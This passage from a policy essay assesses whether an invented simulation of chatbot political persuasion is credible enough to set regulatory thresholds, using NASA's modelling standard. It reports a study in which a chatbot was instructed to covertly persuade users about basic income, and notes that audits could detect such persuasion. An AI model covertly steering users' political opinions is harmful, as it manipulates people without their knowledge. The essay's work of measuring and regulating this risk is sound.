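The simulation falls short on six of the eleven factors, but it meets all the illustrative levels for a yellow cell, which are 1 for use assessment and 2 for every other factor. A credible second simulation would therefore remove all six shortfalls without any new data on real people.

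A separate accuracy criterion guards against this. Before the runs, the regulator decided that the highest plausible value of *m* could be at most twice the lowest. The actual range is 1 to 4, so the highest value is four times the lowest, and the simulation would fail this test in a yellow cell too. It still earned a 3 for uncertainty because that grade depends on whether the team found the full range, not on how narrow the range is.

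### Responding to a shortfall

Some shortfalls are easy to justify. For example, the regulator could accept a 1 for use assessment because this is the simulation's first use. The shortfall in validation is much more serious because it concerns whether *m* is right. The regulator has five main options.

The regulator could gather more evidence, perhaps after improving the simulation. For example, it could give the chatbot to 20% of adults in randomly chosen towns. Support should then rise by 0.6 points more in those towns than elsewhere if *m* is 1, and by 2.4 points more if *m* is 4. With 72 towns in each group, the margin of error is about 1 point. A result of 2.4 would show that the chatbot breaks the limit, since even the bottom of the range would be 1.4. A result of 0.6 wouldn't clear the chatbot, because the true figure could be as high as 1.6. To clear it, the regulator would need about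 450 towns in each group.

In this case, showing that the chatbot is dangerous takes far less evidence than showing that it is safe. The larger trial would also measure the population shift directly, so the regulator would no longer need the simulation for this chatbot. The results would still help validate the simulation for the next chatbot.

Narrowing the context of use takes less work. The regulator could ask whether this chatbot may reach 5% of adults instead of looking for a general threshold. Even if *m* is 4, the population shift is 0.05 × 3 × 4, or 0.6 points, so the chatbot passes across the whole range. An error would also have smaller consequences. If *m* turned out to be 10, the shift would be 1.5 points, which is moderate on the illustrative scale. With ample data on similar systems, the cell would be yellow without a second simulation.

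The regulator could also lower the simulation's influence on the decision by adding other evidence that measures the same thing, as the batch samples do in FDA's example of filling vials. More trials of the chatbot's effect on individuals wouldn't help here, because the doubt is about *m*.

Adding a margin is the simplest option. If the regulator assumes that *m* is 4, the threshold falls from 3.3 points to 1.25, a safety factor of 2.7. NASA requires a record of any such factor and recommends recording which uncertainties it covers. Without that note, an official might later apply the same factor again to cover the same uncertainties, which would lower the threshold to 0.47 points.

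Finally, the regulator could reject the simulation. This would be right if, for example, the simulation had failed to match the discussion groups, because then there would be no reason to trust even the ends of its range.

### What NASA requires in the report

NASA is strict about what a team must tell the decision-maker. A report has to include an explicit warning, with at least a rough estimate of the effect, for each of these problems:

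- acceptance criteria that the model didn't meet
- broken assumptions, or use beyond the model's limits
- warnings and error messages from the program
- doubts about whether the model suits the proposed use
- difficulties in setting it up and running it
- waivers of any requirement
- known defects that nobody has fixed

For several of these items, a missing record also calls for a warning, so a team can't avoid one by not checking.

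The required levels count as acceptance criteria. In the invented case, the report therefore needs six warnings about levels and one about the width of the range. Suppose the regulator's chief scientist also waived the requirement for outsiders to reproduce the results, because the developer wanted an answer within six weeks. The main entries might read:

| Required content | Entry in the invented report |
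|---|---|
| Best estimate | *m* is 1.5, which gives a threshold of 3.3 points |
| Uncertainty, and how the team estimated it | *m* could be anywhere from 1 to 4, based on varying all the settings under three rules |
| Levels and gaps | Six of eleven factors are below the required level. Validation is the most serious, because *m* may be wrong for a real population |
| Unmet accuracy criterion | The range for *m* is fourfold instead of twofold, so the right threshold could be anywhere from 1.25 to 5 points |
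| Waiver | Nobody outside the team reproduced the results, so a coding error could have gone unnoticed |
| Findings of reviews | Outside experts think the simulation may understate how quickly people become suspicious |
| Qualifications | The modellers are experienced programmers, but none has studied persuasion |
| Risks, and the reasons for accepting them | A threshold of 3.3 points could allow a shift of 2.7 points. The team gives no good reason to accept this |

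A minister who saw only the first row would probably approve the chatbot.

NASA also recommends, but does not require, a concluding statement on whether the results are credible enough for the actual use, and a record of any dissenting technical opinions. Both should be compulsory for AI influence thresholds, because a legislator reading about road pricing can't ask the modelers what they really think, as NASA's managers usually can with their engineers.

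### Which uses the simulation could support

The three uses described earlier were choosing the next experiment, comparing two safeguards and setting a threshold. The simulation is good enough for choosing the next experiment because the cell for that use is green and the simulation scores at least the required 1 on every factor.

The simulation isn't yet good enough to compare a warning label with a daily limit on political conversations. A wrong choice would make a difference of a few tenths of a point, which is minor when no vote is due, so the cell is yellow at worst. The comparison is less demanding than a threshold because some errors cancel out. If the simulation overstates *m* by half under both safeguards, the ranking stays the same. But in the earlier example, the individual effects were 0.6 points with the label and 0.8 with the limit, so the limit is better if *m* is more than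 a third higher with the label than with the limit. Nobody in the discussion groups saw a label, so there is no evidence that the simulation gets this difference right. The developer could repeat the groups with labels in half of them.

The simulation can't support a threshold of 3.3 points. It could support a temporary threshold of 1.25 points if the regulator has good reason to believe that *m* is no higher than 4. The regulator doesn't need a precise value for *m*, but does need evidence for this upper limit from outside the simulation.

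### When nobody can get the evidence

A critic could say that the regulator was always going to reject the threshold. The simulation can't reach the required level for validation until the chatbot has been released somewhere, and no new simulation has the history needed to reach the required level for use assessment. If every assessment ends in "insufficient", the method will favour whoever gains from having no threshold. The result is unrestricted release where companies may release products without permission, but where they need approval first, useful products may never reach the public.

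This complaint is largely right about a general threshold for a new kind of AI system, because the system will have been in use for some time before the evidence exists. But it goes too far as a complaint about the method in general. The knee implant model passed, and so did the invented simulation when the question was which experiment to run next. A regulator could also lower the required levels.

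A verdict of "insufficient" applies to the simulation and doesn't show whether the chatbot is harmless, so the law has to specify what happens next.

### Precautionary defaults

A regulator could set a default that applies until someone produces better evidence. For example, it might allow a chatbot whose multiplier is unknown to reach only 5% of adults. With an individual effect of 3 points, *m* would have to exceed 6.7 to break the limit, so the regulator doesn't need a precise estimate of *m*.

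A default also affects who pays for evidence. An AI developer that can't reach the other 95% of the population has a strong reason to pay for a trial in towns.

Defaults have drawbacks, however. Large companies can afford such a trial more easily than small ones, so a strict default could protect the companies that already dominate the market. People also lose access to a chatbot that may be harmless. A cap on each product is easy to get around. If four chatbots run on the same language model and argue for the same policy, each can reach a different 5% of adults, for a total of 20%. The cap would have to cover all products that share a model or an owner.

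### Provisional thresholds with monitoring

A regulator could instead set a cautious threshold, allow release and keep measuring. If *m* is at most 4, the share reached times the average shift must stay below 0.25 points. A chatbot with an effect of 3 points could then reach about 8% of adults. If it reached 20% of adults, its developer would have to reduce the effect to below 1.25 points.

Velez and colleagues, whose results support this approach, recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. They also suggest that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions become more political. Outsiders can look for persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

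Their trial also shows why a single test before release isn't enough. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Three weeks later the share had risen to 60%, without any change to the chatbot's persuasive instructions. If the average shift rose in proportion, a shift of 3 points in testing would grow to more than 5. The increase might be smaller, since users with more openings for persuasion had more persuasive conversations but didn't change their minds more.

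Monitoring is much better at tracking the share of people a chatbot reaches and the average shift in their opinions than at tracking the final effect on society. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change in national opinion, a pollster would need to survey about 39,000 people before and another 39,000 after. Even then, the pollster would not know whether the chatbot had caused the change.

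A provisional threshold can also become permanent if nobody reviews it. NASA requires a model's instructions to state what would make the model obsolete, and a threshold could include similar conditions. It might expire after a year, or as soon as a chatbot can contact users first.

### Comparison with expert judgement

If the regulator rejects the simulation, someone, probably an expert, still has to choose a value for *m*. The fair comparison is therefore between the simulation and that expert, under the same test.

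An expert's estimate of "about 1.5" might score badly on many of NASA's factors. Others can't trace the data behind it or check how the expert combined them, and few experts have a record of predicting how far opinions spread. If five experts give values from 1 to 4, the regulator is no better off than with the simulation and has fewer assumptions to inspect.

Experts can also be wrong about simpler quantities than *m*. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the topic of basic income. They had chosen it because they thought it would come up often, and they had tested their instructions extensively in advance. After five weeks, one in three people in the group had encountered it.

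None of this shows that the simulation is accurate. Its output may look more precise than an expert's guess, and officials may give it more weight for that reason alone. The regulator could ask the modellers and several experts to predict the results of the next discussion groups, publish the predictions before the groups meet, and then compare them with the results. If the simulation's predictions are repeatedly the closest, the regulator has a reason to prefer its range to the experts', even though it failed the formal assessment. But even the closest predictions may be too inaccurate for a 1-point limit. If so, a cap on the number of people reached would protect the public better than relying on either estimate.
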